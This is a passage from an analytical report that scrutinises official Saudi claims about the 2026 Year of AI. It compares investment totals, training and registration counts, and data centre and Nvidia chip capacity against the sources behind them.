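Counting earlier years doesn't bring the total much closer to $9.1 billion either. MAGNiTT's AI total rose 248% in 2025, so the 2024 figure was only about $68 million. Stanford HAI's list of the fifteen places with the most private AI investment between 2013 and 2025 ends with the Emirates, at $4.24 billion, and does not include Saudi Arabia. By that measure, Saudi AI companies raised less than half of $9.1 billion in thirteen years.

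The total for all private capital is close to $9.1 billion, but not all of it went to AI companies. Ninja, a Saudi delivery company, raised $254 million in the largest Middle Eastern venture round of 2025. Somebody may have labeled the total for all sectors as AI funding. If "about 60%" is a rounding of 58%, the total would be exactly $9.1 billion. But this could easily be a coincidence, and Saudi Venture Capital's figure came out four months after the March release.

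Counting state capital and announced spending could quickly close the gap. Adding the AWS and Humain deal to Stanford HAI's $2.03 billion gives about $7 billion, and Saudi Arabia had other projects of similar size. Including them would be defensible in some contexts. Stanford HAI warns that its figures leave out government-backed funding and so probably understate China's AI spending. The same objection applies to Saudi Arabia, where PIF and other state bodies supply much of the money, so actual spending on Saudi AI in 2025 may well have been several times $2.03 billion.

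However, the March release describes the $9.1 billion as funding that AI companies had "secured". If the total includes Amazon's plan to build its own facilities, a Saudi start-up could not use that money to hire engineers. Any part that was PIF paying for Humain would reflect government spending, and investors could infer little from it about private confidence in the sector. SDAIA could show what the figure includes by publishing a list of the deals with the date, type and amount of each.

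### How one deal fits several totals

In November 2025 Humain led a $900 million funding round for Luma AI, a Silicon Valley company that makes video and other media with AI. Martin (2025), in *Saudi firm backs US AI startup's $900 million fundraise*, reports that the other investors included the chipmaker AMD and the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, and that the round valued Luma at more than $4 billion. Under the agreement, Humain is to build a 2 GW computing cluster in Saudi Arabia called Project Halo, with Luma as its main customer.

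The deal would count very differently depending on the question:

| What the total measures | What the Luma deal adds |
|---|---|
| Money raised by companies based in Saudi Arabia | Nothing |
| Money raised by companies based in the United States | $900 million |
| Money that Saudi investors put into AI companies abroad | Humain's share of the $900 million |
| Money raised by AI companies operating in the Kingdom | $900 million, if Luma has operations there |
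| Planned spending on AI infrastructure in the Kingdom | The cost of Project Halo |

Each of these is a legitimate way to count. The OECD, for example, publishes venture investment by the investor's country as well as the overall total. But combining the figures causes problems. A total that included both the full $900 million and the cost of Project Halo would mix money that went to California with money that Humain plans to spend at home. It could also count some money twice. Luma's chief executive, Amit Jain, told Martin that the company needs "an immense amount of compute". As the cluster's main customer, Luma may spend part of what it raised on renting computers from Humain, one of its investors.

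The Luma deal in the fourth line of the table could be part of the $9.1 billion. Zawya described the recipients as "companies operating in the Kingdom", and Luma could qualify because it plans to move more of its resources to Saudi Arabia and develop Arabic models. If the deal was included, one American company would account for a tenth of the Saudi total. There is no evidence that SDAIA or the press agency included it.

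The deal was also useful to both governments. Humain announced it while the Crown Prince was visiting Washington, where he increased Saudi Arabia's promised investment in the United States from $600 billion to $1 trillion. American officials could describe the Luma round as Saudi money coming to the United States, and Saudi officials could present Project Halo as an American company bringing its computing to the Kingdom.

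### Announcements at LEAP 2026

The biggest totals of the Year of AI came from the LEAP technology fair. On the opening day, 31 August, MCIT's *With HRH the Crown Prince's Support, Saudi Arabia Leads AI Era* (2026) put the value of "major launches, investments, and partnerships" at more than $15 billion. After four days of further announcements, MCIT gave the closing total as "nearly $15 billion". The opening figure presumably included deals that companies announced later in the week, since otherwise the total would have grown.

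*Saudi fires up Gulf AI race with $15 billion tech deals* (Hancock, 2026) describes the same sum as "planned technology investments and strategic commitments", which is more accurate than treating it as money invested. MCIT's closing statement includes a planned AWS investment of more than $5.3 billion in its first Saudi cloud region, $1.2 billion from Al Moammar Information Systems to expand its data centres, and $800 million from NHC Innovation for a site that could still be growing in 2033. Most of this spending would be on buildings and equipment that the companies will own.

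Adobe's commitment of more than $4 billion makes up more than a quarter of the LEAP total, but much of it seems to consist of free software. By the end of 2026, Adobe is to offer more than 27 million citizens and residents aged 13 or older a year's free access to Firefly Standard and Express Premium. It will also develop an image model with Humain that reflects Saudi culture. Dividing $4 billion by 27 million gives about $148 per person, which looks like the retail price of a year's subscriptions. MCIT does not explain the valuation or say whether the government is paying Adobe anything. If the $4 billion is mostly a retail value, it includes subscriptions that many people would never have bought and may never use, and the cost to Adobe would be much lower.

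The third day is easier to examine because MCIT published most of the parts. MCIT's *$857 Million in New Investments Boost Momentum on Day Three of LEAP* (2026) includes the following:

| Announcement | Amount | What the money is for |
|---|---|---|
| Nine funding rounds and investments | $126 million | Companies in AI, finance, travel, gaming and other fields |
| Two investment funds | $167 million | Later investment in, or finance for, other companies |
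| Snowflake | $300 million | The American data company's expansion in the Kingdom to 2030 |
| Alfanar | $150 million | Manufacturing parts for data centres |
| Remainder | about $114 million | No amounts given |

Only the first row resembles the venture rounds that MAGNiTT counts. That row makes up 15% of the day's total, and only some of the companies in it work mainly on AI. The money in the second row could appear again in a future total when the funds invest it.

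MCIT also overstated what was new in the second row. The fund that lends to small and medium-sized businesses grew by $40 million, from $26.7 million to $66.7 million, but MCIT's combined figure adds the whole $66.7 million to the other fund's $100 million. The extra $26.7 million is small, but it shows how a total of "new announcements" can include existing money.

The totals for 2026 were no better than those for 2025, before the designation. MCIT's *Saudi Arabia Solidifies Its Position as a Regional and Global Hub* (2025) gave $14.9 billion for the 2025 fair, almost the same as the closing total in 2026. The third day of the 2026 fair brought less than half the amount that Arab News' *Saudi Arabia unveils $1.78bn investments to advance AI, digital talent* reports for the corresponding day in 2025. The war had delayed the 2026 fair by four months, according to Hancock, so matching the previous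 year's total may have been an achievement.

It is too early to tell how much of the 2025 money has produced anything. MEED's *Saudi Arabia attracts $14.9bn in tech investments* (2025) describes companies as having "pledged" it, and the largest item it mentions is a $5 billion data centre by DataVolt and the developer Neom, due to operate by 2028. Annahar's *Arab AI billions face their first real test in 2026* (2026) argued in January that the coming year would show which of the Gulf's pledges became working infrastructure and which "remain headline numbers". Projects due as late as DataVolt's will take longer to judge. MCIT could help by publishing each year how much companies had spent of the total announced at the previous fair.

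### Start-up funding during the year

MAGNiTT's total for venture funding across all Saudi sectors rose by 145% in 2025. Semafor's *Mideast venture deals hit record in 2025* (2026) reports that almost half of the money in Middle Eastern deals came from global fund managers, also a record. Local and often government-backed funds had dominated in earlier years. The global managers' share is better evidence of outside interest than any of the LEAP totals, because these investors had put money into particular companies at an agreed price.

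The regional market then weakened. Clowes (2026), in *UAE and Saudi Arabia account for almost 90% of $2.98 billion*, reported in October that regional start-up funding had fallen by 7% and the number of deals by a third, so the average deal must have grown by almost 40%. Start-ups in Saudi Arabia and the Emirates raised every round of $100 million or more.

These figures cover start-ups of every kind, so they do not show whether Saudi AI companies did better or worse than the rest. The war is one possible cause of the fall in deals, and the greater caution that MAGNiTT had already noticed among investors in 2025 is another. The designation did not set off a general boom in start-up investment across the region. The figures also suggest that small companies had a harder year than large ones, which matters for the Year of AI because stimulating start-ups is one of the five goals in SDAIA's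 guidelines.

### The World Bank's top ten

In August, MCIT announced that the *World Development Report 2026*, the World Bank's annual study of a theme in economic development, had ranked Saudi Arabia among the top ten countries for private AI investment. MCIT did not give an amount or say where the data came from.

The World Bank ranking probably comes from Stanford HAI's index, whose 2025 list puts the Kingdom tenth, with the $2.03 billion. If so, the two rankings are one piece of evidence, and officials should not cite them as two. MCIT also mentions that its minister, Abdullah Alswaha, sat on the World Bank report's advisory panel. His role would not have affected the ranking if the World Bank simply took it from Stanford, but it makes the report less independent than MCIT's phrase "international recognition" implies.

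Tenth place is a real achievement for a country with a young technology industry. Middle East AI News' *UAE, Saudi Arabia leadership highlighted in Stanford AI Index* calls it a significant position for an economy outside the G7. The amounts put it in proportion:

| Place | Country | Private AI investment in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | United States | $285.9 billion |
| 2 | China | $12.4 billion |
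| 3 | United Kingdom | $5.9 billion |
| 9 | Australia | $2.5 billion |
| 10 | Saudi Arabia | $2.0 billion |
| 11 | Singapore | $1.8 billion |
| 12 | South Korea | $1.8 billion |

Saudi Arabia received 0.6% of the world total, and American companies received about 141 times as much. The countries around tenth place are close together. Saudi Arabia would have ranked twelfth with $250 million less, which is about the size of Ninja's round. Its rank could easily change in the next edition without any change in the industry.

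Another Stanford HAI list suggests that the Saudi money went to relatively few companies. It ranks fifteen places by the number of AI companies that received their first recorded funding in 2025. Saudi Arabia is not on the list, which ends with Spain at 33 companies. Singapore, which attracted less money than Saudi Arabia, had 49.

The World Bank report also supports Saudi policy less than MCIT's announcement suggests. In its chapter on the AI industry, the World Bank argues that countries outside the few established centres will find it very expensive to build advanced chips, data centres and models from scratch, and that adopting and adapting what others have built costs less. Saudi Arabia is attempting both through Humain, and it can afford more than most of the countries the World Bank has in mind. But a high investment ranking shows how much investors have spent, and the World Bank argues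 that many countries could get much of the benefit for less.

### The 56% rise in government spending

The March release also says the government raised its spending on emerging technologies by more than 56% in 2024. The source of this figure is unclear too. Zawya and CXO Insight ME repeat the percentage and the year, but neither gives the amount spent in 2023 or 2024 or names the body that measured the increase. The figure may come from a budget document or a procurement report that the press agency did not cite.

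The percentage is hard to interpret without the base amount. An increase in spending from 100 million riyals to 156 million would fit the claim, as would one from 10 billion to 15.6 billion. The percentage also depends on whether the government counted budgets, signed contracts or actual payments. A single large contract signed in December 2024 could sharply raise the total for signed contracts while hardly affecting the total for payments.

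"Emerging technologies" also covers more than AI, so AI spending could have grown by much more or much less than 56% in 2024. The government spent this money more than a year before the Cabinet named the Year of AI. A comparable figure for 2026 that included the amounts spent and listed AI separately would be the first direct evidence of whether public bodies spent more on AI during that year.

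## Official counts of people trained and companies registered

Saudi agencies often cite two large counts as signs of progress in AI: the more than one million citizens trained through SAMAI, SDAIA's free online programme, and the roughly 24,700 commercial registrations for AI activities. Both are administrative counts, or totals of the records an agency creates in its ordinary work. Such counts are easy to produce and usually accurate about the records themselves. However, certificates and registrations are outputs, which can grow without changing the outcomes that the goals in SDAIA's guidelines depend on, such as whether people use what they learned, find better jobs or build companies with customers.

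### How SAMAI works

SDAIA launched SAMAI in September 2024 with the ministries responsible for education and for human resources, according to Saudi Gazette (2025). Its full name is One Million Saudis in AI, so the target was in the title. Okaz describes the process:

1. A Saudi citizen registers on the programme's website. Any citizen can take part, and the course is free.
2. The trainee works through the material online, in Arabic, from anywhere in the world.
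3. After finishing the training hours, the trainee receives a certificate accredited by SDAIA.

Okaz does not give the number of hours or mention a test, so the certificate shows an employer that someone finished an introductory course, but not how well they understood the material.

The course covers AI applications, ethics and practical tools for business and daily life. Joudah (2026), in *Saudi Arabia trains over 1m people in push for ethical AI*, quotes Ahmed Al-Ghamdi, who runs SDAIA's capacity-building sector, as saying that responsible use and data protection were an important part of the training. These subjects suit a general audience but would not prepare anyone to build an AI system, and SDAIA does not claim that they do.

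SAMAI added 94,000 people in just over three weeks, or about 4,000 a day, according to Middle East AI News' *SAMAI AI training reaches 424,000 Saudi citizens*. The article calls them "participants" and "learners" but also says the programme had "trained" 42% of its target, the same ambiguity as in the March release.

### From one million to 1.56 million

| Date | Number of people | What the number covers |
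|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | More than 1 million | SAMAI |
| April 2026 | More than 1.1 million | SAMAI's first phase |
| June 2026 | More than 1.56 million | All of SDAIA's training programmes |

*A National Celebration*, the Saudi Ministry of Education's official announcement from November 2025, says that SAMAI had trained more than one million citizens and given them certificates. Further down, it says that more than one million citizens had registered. Both statements could be true, but free online courses usually lose most of the people who sign up. If SAMAI kept nearly all of them, that would be remarkable, and SDAIA could prove it by publishing the numbers of registrations and certificates together.

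The ministry also reports that 52% of participants were women, 70% were employed and 30% were students. Employees and students add up to 100%, so nobody was counted as retired, unemployed or a parent at home, although SAMAI was open to all of these groups. The figures therefore don't show whether the course reached people looking for work, perhaps because the registration form offered only two choices.

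The 2022 census counted about 18.8 million Saudi citizens, so 1.1 million trainees would be about 6% of them. Fast Company Middle East's *SDAIA's AI training reaches one million Saudis, with women making up 52%* reports that SDAIA's spokesperson, Majed Al-Shehri, put the share at around 9% of the working-age population. That implies about 11 million working-age people, which is plausible for citizens but much too low for all residents. The 9% figure may also be slightly too high, because schoolchildren could take the course.

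Arab News' *More than 1 million Saudis trained in AI via SAMAI initiative* (2025) words the same statistic confusingly, stating that, of the million, "9 percent are working-age Saudis who have earned AI skills certificates". Read literally, that would mean only about 90,000 working-age people had earned one. Al-Shehri's version makes more sense and fits the ministry's announcement.

The second phase, SAMAI 2, is for public employees. SDAIA's president and the education minister launched it in April 2026 with 11 ministries, including health, finance, justice, education and energy. MCIT is not among them. Middle East AI News' *Saudi Arabia launches SAMAI 2 workforce AI initiative* (2026) says the training will focus on uses of AI in each ministry's field, and puts the public workforce at about 1.2 million. Saudi Gazette (2026) lists responsible use, productivity and efficiency among the aims.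 Neither report gives a target for the number of employees to train.

Okaz (2026) reported that more than 1.56 million citizens had benefited from SDAIA's training programmes by June. Subtracting SAMAI's first phase leaves about 460,000 for all other training, including the first two months of SAMAI 2, and Okaz does not break this figure down further. Some people may be counted more than once. If 70% of the first phase's trainees had jobs, as the ministry's breakdown suggests, about 770,000 of them were working, many presumably for the government. A civil servant who took both courses would be counted twice if SDAIA counts course places rather than people.

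### Who counts as a specialist

The March release said that the Kingdom had trained more than 11,000 specialists in data and AI. Three months later, Okaz put the number at about 14,500 "specialists and experts". Neither source defines these terms, so the counts could include data analysts with professional certificates, researchers with doctorates, or people who had finished a short technical course.

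The increase is hard to explain by training alone. If SDAIA trained the first 11,000 over the six and a half years from its founding to March 2026, it averaged about 1,700 a year. Training another 3,500 in three months would be about eight times that rate. SDAIA has probably expanded its courses, so the average understates its recent pace, but an eightfold jump would still be surprising. The March figure may have been out of date when the press agency published it, or adding "experts" may have widened the category.

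Okaz also reports that SDAIA had launched a national framework of professional standards. That could eventually supply a definition of a specialist, if SDAIA recounted its specialists by the framework's requirements and published how many people met each one. Even by the June count, specialists make up less than 1% of the beneficiaries, so the total of 1.56 million mainly measures basic AI education and is of little use for estimating the supply of engineers.

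SDAIA had also trained 278 government leaders by June. This is the smallest of its training figures, but training senior officials could matter more than the number suggests, because they decide what their organisations buy and which projects go ahead. SDAIA would have to look at what those officials did afterwards to find out whether the training had this effect.

### Schools and universities

The government's National Curriculum Center, working with the education ministry, MCIT and SDAIA, adopted an AI curriculum for every stage of general education from the 2025–26 school year. The curriculum could have a larger effect than SAMAI, because it reaches children who would never volunteer for an online course and each year's lessons can build on the last. That school year began about six months before the Year of AI was designated, so the designation cannot have caused the curriculum.

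No published evaluation of that first year appears to exist. A useful one would report how many hours of lessons pupils received, how many teachers had training in the subject and how pupils did on a common test. A national curriculum does not guarantee that every school teaches the subject well, especially when few teachers studied it themselves.

Universities also have a new mandatory AI curriculum, which the government announced before the designation. The conference where SAMAI 2 began produced 40 new academic programmes at 14 universities, according to Okaz. These probably account for most of the "more than 40" that SDAIA's president announced in September. Most of the students have barely started, so it is too soon for results in graduation or employment data.

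### What a commercial registration shows

In September 2026, Arab News' *Saudi Arabia's AI commercial registrations jump 31% amid Year of AI push* (2026) reported 24,552 registrations for AI activities. This is the total on the register, built up over many years. It grew by a little under 6,000 over twelve months.

People and companies that do business in the Kingdom normally have to register with the Ministry of Commerce. The *Commercial Register Law* (2024), in an official translation from the Bureau of Experts at the Council of Ministers, requires an application to include the applicant's identity, a trade name, the legal form, the capital, the managers and an address. The law's list does not include customers, staff, revenue or a working product. Under Article 9, a merchant can register several activities, even unrelated ones. Under Article 12, the registrar is not responsible for the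 accuracy of what merchants submit, although a merchant who gives incorrect data can be fined up to 50,000 riyals (about $13,300).

The activities come from a national classification based on a United Nations standard. *The National Classification for the Economic Activities* (2021), from the state statistics authority GASTAT, uses six-digit codes to divide computer programming into narrower fields such as robotics and virtual reality. The definitions are broad, and robotics, for example, includes assembling hardware, programming applications and "business development". The AI count appears to cover one activity in the same group, "artificial intelligence technologies".

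GASTAT classifies an establishment by its main activity, whereas the register lets a business add AI to a long list of activities. For example, Saleh Abdulaziz Al Rashed & Sons Co. (2026), a listed company whose existing objects include quarrying and metal products, proposed new articles of association in April that include AI technologies, along with dry cleaning, horse training, mobile ice cream vans and the repair of hand grenades. This is not improper, since broad objects save a company from changing its articles whenever it tries something new. But if the company registers all of these activities, it could add one to the AI count without employing any programmers.

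The ministry's other counts also suggest that many businesses list activities they barely pursue. Arab News' *Saudi Vision 2030 sectors fuel company growth as 192k firms register* (2026) gives 11,725 registrations for virtual and augmented reality at the end of 2025, more than the 9,766 for cybersecurity. The country is unlikely to have so many working virtual-reality businesses. The AI count could also miss some real AI companies, such as a firm that builds AI into hospital software but registers only as a medical software maker.

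Idle businesses can remain in the total too. The Saudi Ministry of Commerce's *Most important differences between the previous and new laws* (2024) explains that registrations no longer expire. The owner confirms the data once a year, and the registrar suspends the registration if the confirmation is more than 90 days late. The new law also ended the requirement for separate subsidiary registrations. Ending expiry would tend to raise the count and ending subsidiary registrations would tend to lower it, so comparisons between counts from before and after the law need some caution.

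### Growth before and after the designation

The figures below for 2021 to 2025 come from the ministry, as reported in Middle East AI News' *Saudi AI company registrations triple in four years* (2026). The September 2026 figure comes from *سجلات أنشطة الذكاء الاصطناعي في السعودية تنمو 31% خلال 2026* (2026), in the Saudi business newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah.

| End of | AI registrations | Growth over 12 months |
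|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 5,762 | – |
| 2022 | 7,262 | 26% |
| 2023 | 10,366 | 43% |
| 2024 | 14,585 | 41% |
| 2025 | 19,638 | 35% |
| September 2026 | 24,693 | 31% |

Registrations grew faster in percentage terms before the designation, and their growth rate has fallen since 2023. More than five of the latest twelve months came before the Cabinet's decision, so it is fairer to compare the first nine months of each year. Registrations grew by 29% in that period of 2025 and by 26% in the same period of 2026, although the number added rose from 4,261 to 5,055. Middle East AI News wrote that growth had accelerated every year to 2025, which is true of the number added but not of the percentage.

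Other technology activities help to separate the designation from general trends. From calendar 2025 to the year ending September 2026, growth fell from 34% to 31% for AI, from 27% to 22% for cybersecurity and from 27% to 25% for electronic games. AI slowed about as much as activities that had no named year. (The 34% comes from the ministry's count in January, before it revised the 2025 total upwards.)

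Cloud computing grew 35% in the year to September, faster than AI. It also led in the middle of the year, when Akhbaar24's *سجلات الذكاء الاصطناعي ترتفع 33% والحوسبة السحابية 42%* (2026) reported growth of 42% for cloud computing and 33% for AI. These figures contradict Arab News' statement in September that AI grew fastest among the Vision 2030 sectors, unless the ministry left cloud computing out of that group.

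Akhbaar24 reports 22,591 AI registrations at the end of June, and Zawya's *Saudi commercial registrations reach 1.9mln as AI, tourism sectors drive growth* reports about 1.92 million active registrations of all kinds. AI therefore appeared on only about 1.2% of them.

Older reports do not fit the table. Arab News' *Saudi tech sector surges with spike in AI and Cloud service registrations* (2024) gives 8,948 registrations for the second quarter of 2024, fewer than the table shows for the end of 2023. The Saudi Ministry of Commerce's *474,000 active commercial registrations for establishments are owned by youth* (2025) gives 14,409 for June 2025, fewer than the table shows six months earlier. The 2025 announcement is about business owners aged 18 to 40, so its figure may leave out older owners. The 2024 mismatch has no obvious explanation. Combining figures from different announcements could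 therefore produce very different growth rates.

### What would show an effect

Officials and the press often describe outputs, such as the number of people trained, as though they were outcomes. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Saudi Arabia Prepares for the AI Age by Building National Talent* (2026) says that education and training programmes are making the labour market readier for a digital economy. That may be true, but the number of people trained is not enough to establish it. SDAIA does not appear to have published SAMAI's completion rate, test results from before and after the course, or a study of what trainees did next.

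Employment records would help, and SDAIA is unusually well placed to use them because it runs many of the government's data systems. It could check whether certificate holders later moved into different jobs or earned more. But a simple comparison with everyone else would overstate the programme's effect, because people who volunteer for an AI course are probably more ambitious or more comfortable with technology than those who do not, and might have done better anyway. AI use is also growing among people who never took a course, so without a comparison group, a rise in use among trainees would be weak evidence that the training caused it.

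SDAIA could use SAMAI 2 to test whether the training improves ministries' work. The 11 ministries cannot train everyone at once, so SDAIA could choose at random which offices go first and compare them with offices still waiting. The ministries already record how long they take to answer requests and process applications, and could check whether the trained offices became faster without making more mistakes. The test would cost little, but SDAIA would need to plan it before most staff had taken the course.

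The ministry could publish how many company registrations list AI as the main activity and how many of those businesses have employees and revenue. Surveys can also show whether ordinary businesses use AI. Arab News' *Saudi AI adoption among businesses rises to 33% in 2025* (2026) reports GASTAT's finding that 33.1% of businesses used AI in 2025. Most of those businesses buy AI from someone else, so the finding cannot show how many of the 24,693 registrations belong to companies that build or sell it.

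## Data centres, chips and electricity

Hexagon, the government data centre in Riyadh, has a planned capacity of 480 MW, the figure given in the March release. SDAIA laid the foundation stone in January 2026, and the project is due for completion in December 2029. Most of the AI computing capacity that Saudi Arabia announced in 2025 and 2026 is also unfinished, and construction has not started on much of it. Humain has the largest plans and aims for 1.9 GW by 2030, but its Nvidia-based cloud service was running on 1.1 MW in September 2026.

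### Megawatts, chips and stages

Developers usually give a data centre's size in megawatts because the power supply limits how many computers it can run. Some figures cover only the computers, while others include cooling and other equipment, which can add a fifth or more. The figures also don't distinguish AI from other computing, such as processing a bank's records. *AI and Energy* (Alshehri, AlFattani and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Saudi energy think tank KAPSARC, puts the power demand of a rack of ordinary servers at 5 to 8 kilowatts and that of a rack of AI servers at 30 kilowatts or more. A hall built for ordinary servers therefore usually needs new power and cooling equipment before it can hold many AI servers.

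Counting chips gives a better idea of how much AI a site can run. Most of the chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), which do many calculations at once. The type of chip also matters, since each new generation does much more work than the last.

A project can pass through six stages, though not always in this order:

| Stage | What has happened | Useful evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | Companies have described a plan | Official statements |
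| Licensed | Authorities have approved the site, its power connection or its chips | Permits, export licences |
| Under construction | Contractors are building | Contract awards, satellite images |
| Powered | Electricity reaches the site | Utility records |
| Filled with chips | Computers are in place | Delivery records, company accounts |
| In use | Customers run work on them | Named customers, usage figures |

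Official statements are often the only source for a project's operating capacity, but they usually come from the bodies promoting it. Company filings are better evidence of spending, because auditors check the accounts and regulators can punish false ones. Humain is not publicly listed, so most of what it discloses comes in press releases. Aramco is listed and now owns 49% of Humain, so its accounts may include more about it.

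An export licence limits how many chips a company may buy but does not show that any have arrived. Satellite images can show whether a site has a roof, a substation and cooling equipment, but not which chips are inside or whether anyone is using them.

### Hexagon and Shaheen III

SDAIA held a foundation-stone ceremony for Hexagon, a government data centre in Riyadh, on 1 January 2026 (Arab News, *Foundation stone laid for Saudi govt data center in Riyadh*). It expects the site to reach 480 MW "upon completion" (Fast Company Middle East, *SDAIA launches construction of world's largest government data center*). MEED Projects' database entry *SDAIA* values the whole project at $2.4 billion and gives a completion date of December 2029. MEED Projects lists the same date for the first phase, a $267 million contract, so there may be no usable capacity before then.

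Saudi Arabia had 467 MW of operating data centre capacity across more than 60 sites in the first quarter of 2026, according to MCIT's *Saudi Arabia Ranks Second Globally in Data Center Market Attractiveness* (2026). Hexagon alone would exceed that total if it were running at 480 MW.

"The world's largest government data facility" therefore describes what Hexagon should become. The site already has a certified Tier IV design, according to MEA Tech Watch's *Work begins on massive government data centre for Saudi Arabia*. Tier IV is the top reliability grade from the Uptime Institute, an American advisory body that can certify a design before it is built. Hexagon is to host more than 290 government systems. Many of these will be ordinary databases and online services, so even when the building is finished, not all of its 480 MW will go to AI computing.

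The release's other computing claim is the launch of Shaheen III, a supercomputer that is now in use. King Abdullah University of Science and Technology (KAUST), on the Red Sea coast, ordered it from Hewlett Packard Enterprise in 2022. One part uses conventional processors, which suit simulations of climate and oil reservoirs, for example. Another has about 2,800 Nvidia GH200 chips, which also suit AI. KAUST's researchers, outside universities and industrial partners use the machine, but start-ups cannot simply rent it as they would a commercial cloud.

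### National capacity

Data centre capacity grew from 68 MW in 2021 to 440 MW in 2025, according to MCIT. Alshehri and colleagues counted 290.5 MW in 58 facilities in 2024. If both sources measured capacity in the same way, the country added about 150 MW in 2025. It added another 27 MW in the first quarter of 2026, but the Cabinet named the Year of AI only three weeks before the quarter ended, so the designation can have had almost nothing to do with that increase.

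The ministry does not seem to have published a newer figure. It repeated the first-quarter number in August, in MCIT's *Saudi Arabia Reshapes the Future of the Digital Economy* (2026). An investor brochure from the same month, MCIT's *KSA's National Service Catalogue for AI Data Centers* (2026), gives about 470 MW on one page and "500MW+" of existing capacity on another. The larger figure might include recent openings or might be generously rounded up. Al-Kinani (2026), in *Saudi Arabia’s AI race puts power infrastructure to the test*, dates the 467 MW to early 2023, which must be a mistake because it is inconsistent with the growth that MCIT reports.

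The official goal is 3 GW of capacity by 2030. Reaching it would take about 530 MW of new capacity a year from the spring of 2026 to the end of 2030, three and a half times what the country seems to have added in 2025. MCIT's brochure describes the 3 GW as AI capacity, which would make the goal harder to reach because much of today's 467 MW serves other purposes.

| Forecast or goal for 2030 | Capacity |
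|---|---|
| Forecast reported by Semafor | 1 GW |
| KAPSARC study, low growth | about 1.05 GW |
| KAPSARC study, moderate growth | about 2 GW |
| Official goal | 3 GW |
| KAPSARC study, high growth | up to 4.1 GW |

The forecast in Semafor's *Saudi data center capacity projected to boom, but financing a challenge* (2026) is close to continued growth at the 2021–2025 average of 93 MW a year. Alshehri and colleagues call their low case a "credible and conservative planning baseline", because developers may delay or drop some announced projects. Reaching 1 GW would still more than double today's capacity.

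Money is one obstacle. MCIT counts 56.2 billion riyals ($15 billion) invested so far in data centres and other digital infrastructure, and its brochure puts capital funding by 2030 at $130 billion.

### Chips from the United States

Humain needs American permission to buy the best chips. On 19 November 2025 the US government approved sales to Humain and to G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates. The US Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* allows each company to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s, which are Blackwell-generation chips. *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia* (Soliman, 2026) describes the decision as part of a wider American policy of "Compute Diplomacy" in the Gulf.

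The approval depends on "rigorous security and reporting requirements", which the department did not spell out. At the time of the announcement, its export-control bureau was still discussing them with the two companies and was to monitor compliance. Such conditions usually cover who can enter a site, who can use its computers remotely and how the owner accounts for each chip.

It is hard to tell what has happened to the licence since. Global Trade Alert's *Commerce Department authorizes advanced chip exports to UAE and Saudi Arabia* (2025) lists the approval as in force with no end date, but the entry dates from the day of the announcement. The Commerce Department promised to keep supporting exports to Saudi Arabia but did not say how many more chips it would allow. US law keeps most information about individual export licences confidential, so the department could have approved more chips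 without telling the public.

In October 2026 Humain announced up to 84 MW of new Nvidia computing, as The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) first reported. The first phase is 14 MW for about 6,000 Blackwell GPUs, according to EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026). These figures make it possible to estimate how much power the 35,000 chips would need.

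1. Dividing 14 MW by 6,000 gives 2.33 kW per GPU. This is well above what the GPU itself uses, because the figure includes a share of the other equipment.
2. Assume that each of the 35,000 approved chips is one GPU and needs the same 2.33 kW.
3. Multiplying 35,000 by 2.33 kW gives about 82 MW.

The second assumption matters most because the department did not say whether it was counting single GPUs or pairs. Nvidia's GB300 products attach two GPUs to one conventional processor. If the department meant pairs, the result would be about 163 MW. Newer chips would also change the result. Humain plans 70 MW for about 21,000 of Nvidia's next-generation Vera Rubin GPUs, or 3.33 kW each.

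Neither Humain nor the US government seems to have published a total for deliveries, but the same arithmetic gives a rough idea. Ismail (2026), in *HUMAIN launches NVIDIA-powered AI Cloud in Saudi Arabia*, reports that 1.1 MW was operating on 1 September. At 2.33 kW per GPU, that is about 470 GPUs, or little more than 1% of the approved number. Humain may have received many more that it had not yet switched on. It also uses AMD chips.

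### Humain's programme

Humain aims for 1.9 GW of capacity by 2030. Its 2034 goal is usually given as about 6 GW, but Middle East AI News reports up to 6.6 GW, and S&P Global reports 6.6 GW from sites near Riyadh and Dammam. The larger figure does not fit with the national goal for 2034, which Al-Kinani gives as 6.9 GW. If Humain built 6.6 GW of that, everyone else would have 0.3 GW, less than the country has today. Either the national goal leaves out ordinary data centres or the two targets were set separately.

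The first two sites are in Riyadh and Dammam. In 2025, RCR Wireless' *Humain to launch DCs with US chips in early 2026* reported that construction had begun on both, with 100 MW planned for each. If the 82 MW estimate is right, the chips the US approved in November 2025 would use less than half of the combined 200 MW. Humain does not appear to have said how much of either site was powered by the end of 2026. The war may have delayed the work, but the company has given no public explanation.

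Humain has confirmed a 1.1 MW Nvidia cluster and says customers use more than 90% of it. This is weak evidence of demand for 1.9 GW, because the cluster is so small and at least one customer, the Ministry of Commerce, is part of the government that founded Humain. Middle East AI News nevertheless takes the usage figure as confirmation that demand exceeds supply.

Much of the October announcement probably repeated earlier plans. In September Humain had already said that its cloud would grow to 35.1 MW by 2027. The October plan gave the cloud 14 MW of Blackwell chips and 20 MW of Vera Rubin chips, which, with the 1.1 MW already running, adds up to exactly 35.1 MW. If that is not a coincidence, the only new part was 50 MW of Vera Rubin chips for an unnamed American customer, which Humain hoped to have ready by June 2027. Both Vera Rubin projects still depended on final agreements.

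#### Partnerships with chip companies and cloud providers

Nvidia's partnership with Humain began in May 2025 with a plan for up to 500 MW over five years, starting with 18,000 GB300s. Six months later the companies spoke of up to 600,000 GPUs over three years, divided between Saudi Arabia and the United States, but did not say how many would go to each country. At 2.33 kW each, all 600,000 would need 1.4 GW.

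In November 2025, Elon Musk's AI company xAI and Humain announced a data centre of more than 500 MW, which would be xAI's first very large site outside the United States. xAI's first cluster with Humain was to use the 18,000 chips that Nvidia had announced in May, so the same chips have appeared in two announcements. There is no public confirmation that work on the 500 MW site has begun.

Humain also has chip agreements with AMD, worth $10 billion and covering 500 MW over five years, and with Qualcomm, covering 200 MW from 2026 (Fortune, 2025). AMD's MI355X systems are already serving customers, according to TradeArabia's *AMD, Cisco and HUMAIN expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026). TelecomTV's *Tareq Amin’s Humain flexes its AI muscle* reports that Adobe is moving some of its AI work in the region to Humain's Qualcomm chips. Neither report gives the number of chips or megawatts in use.

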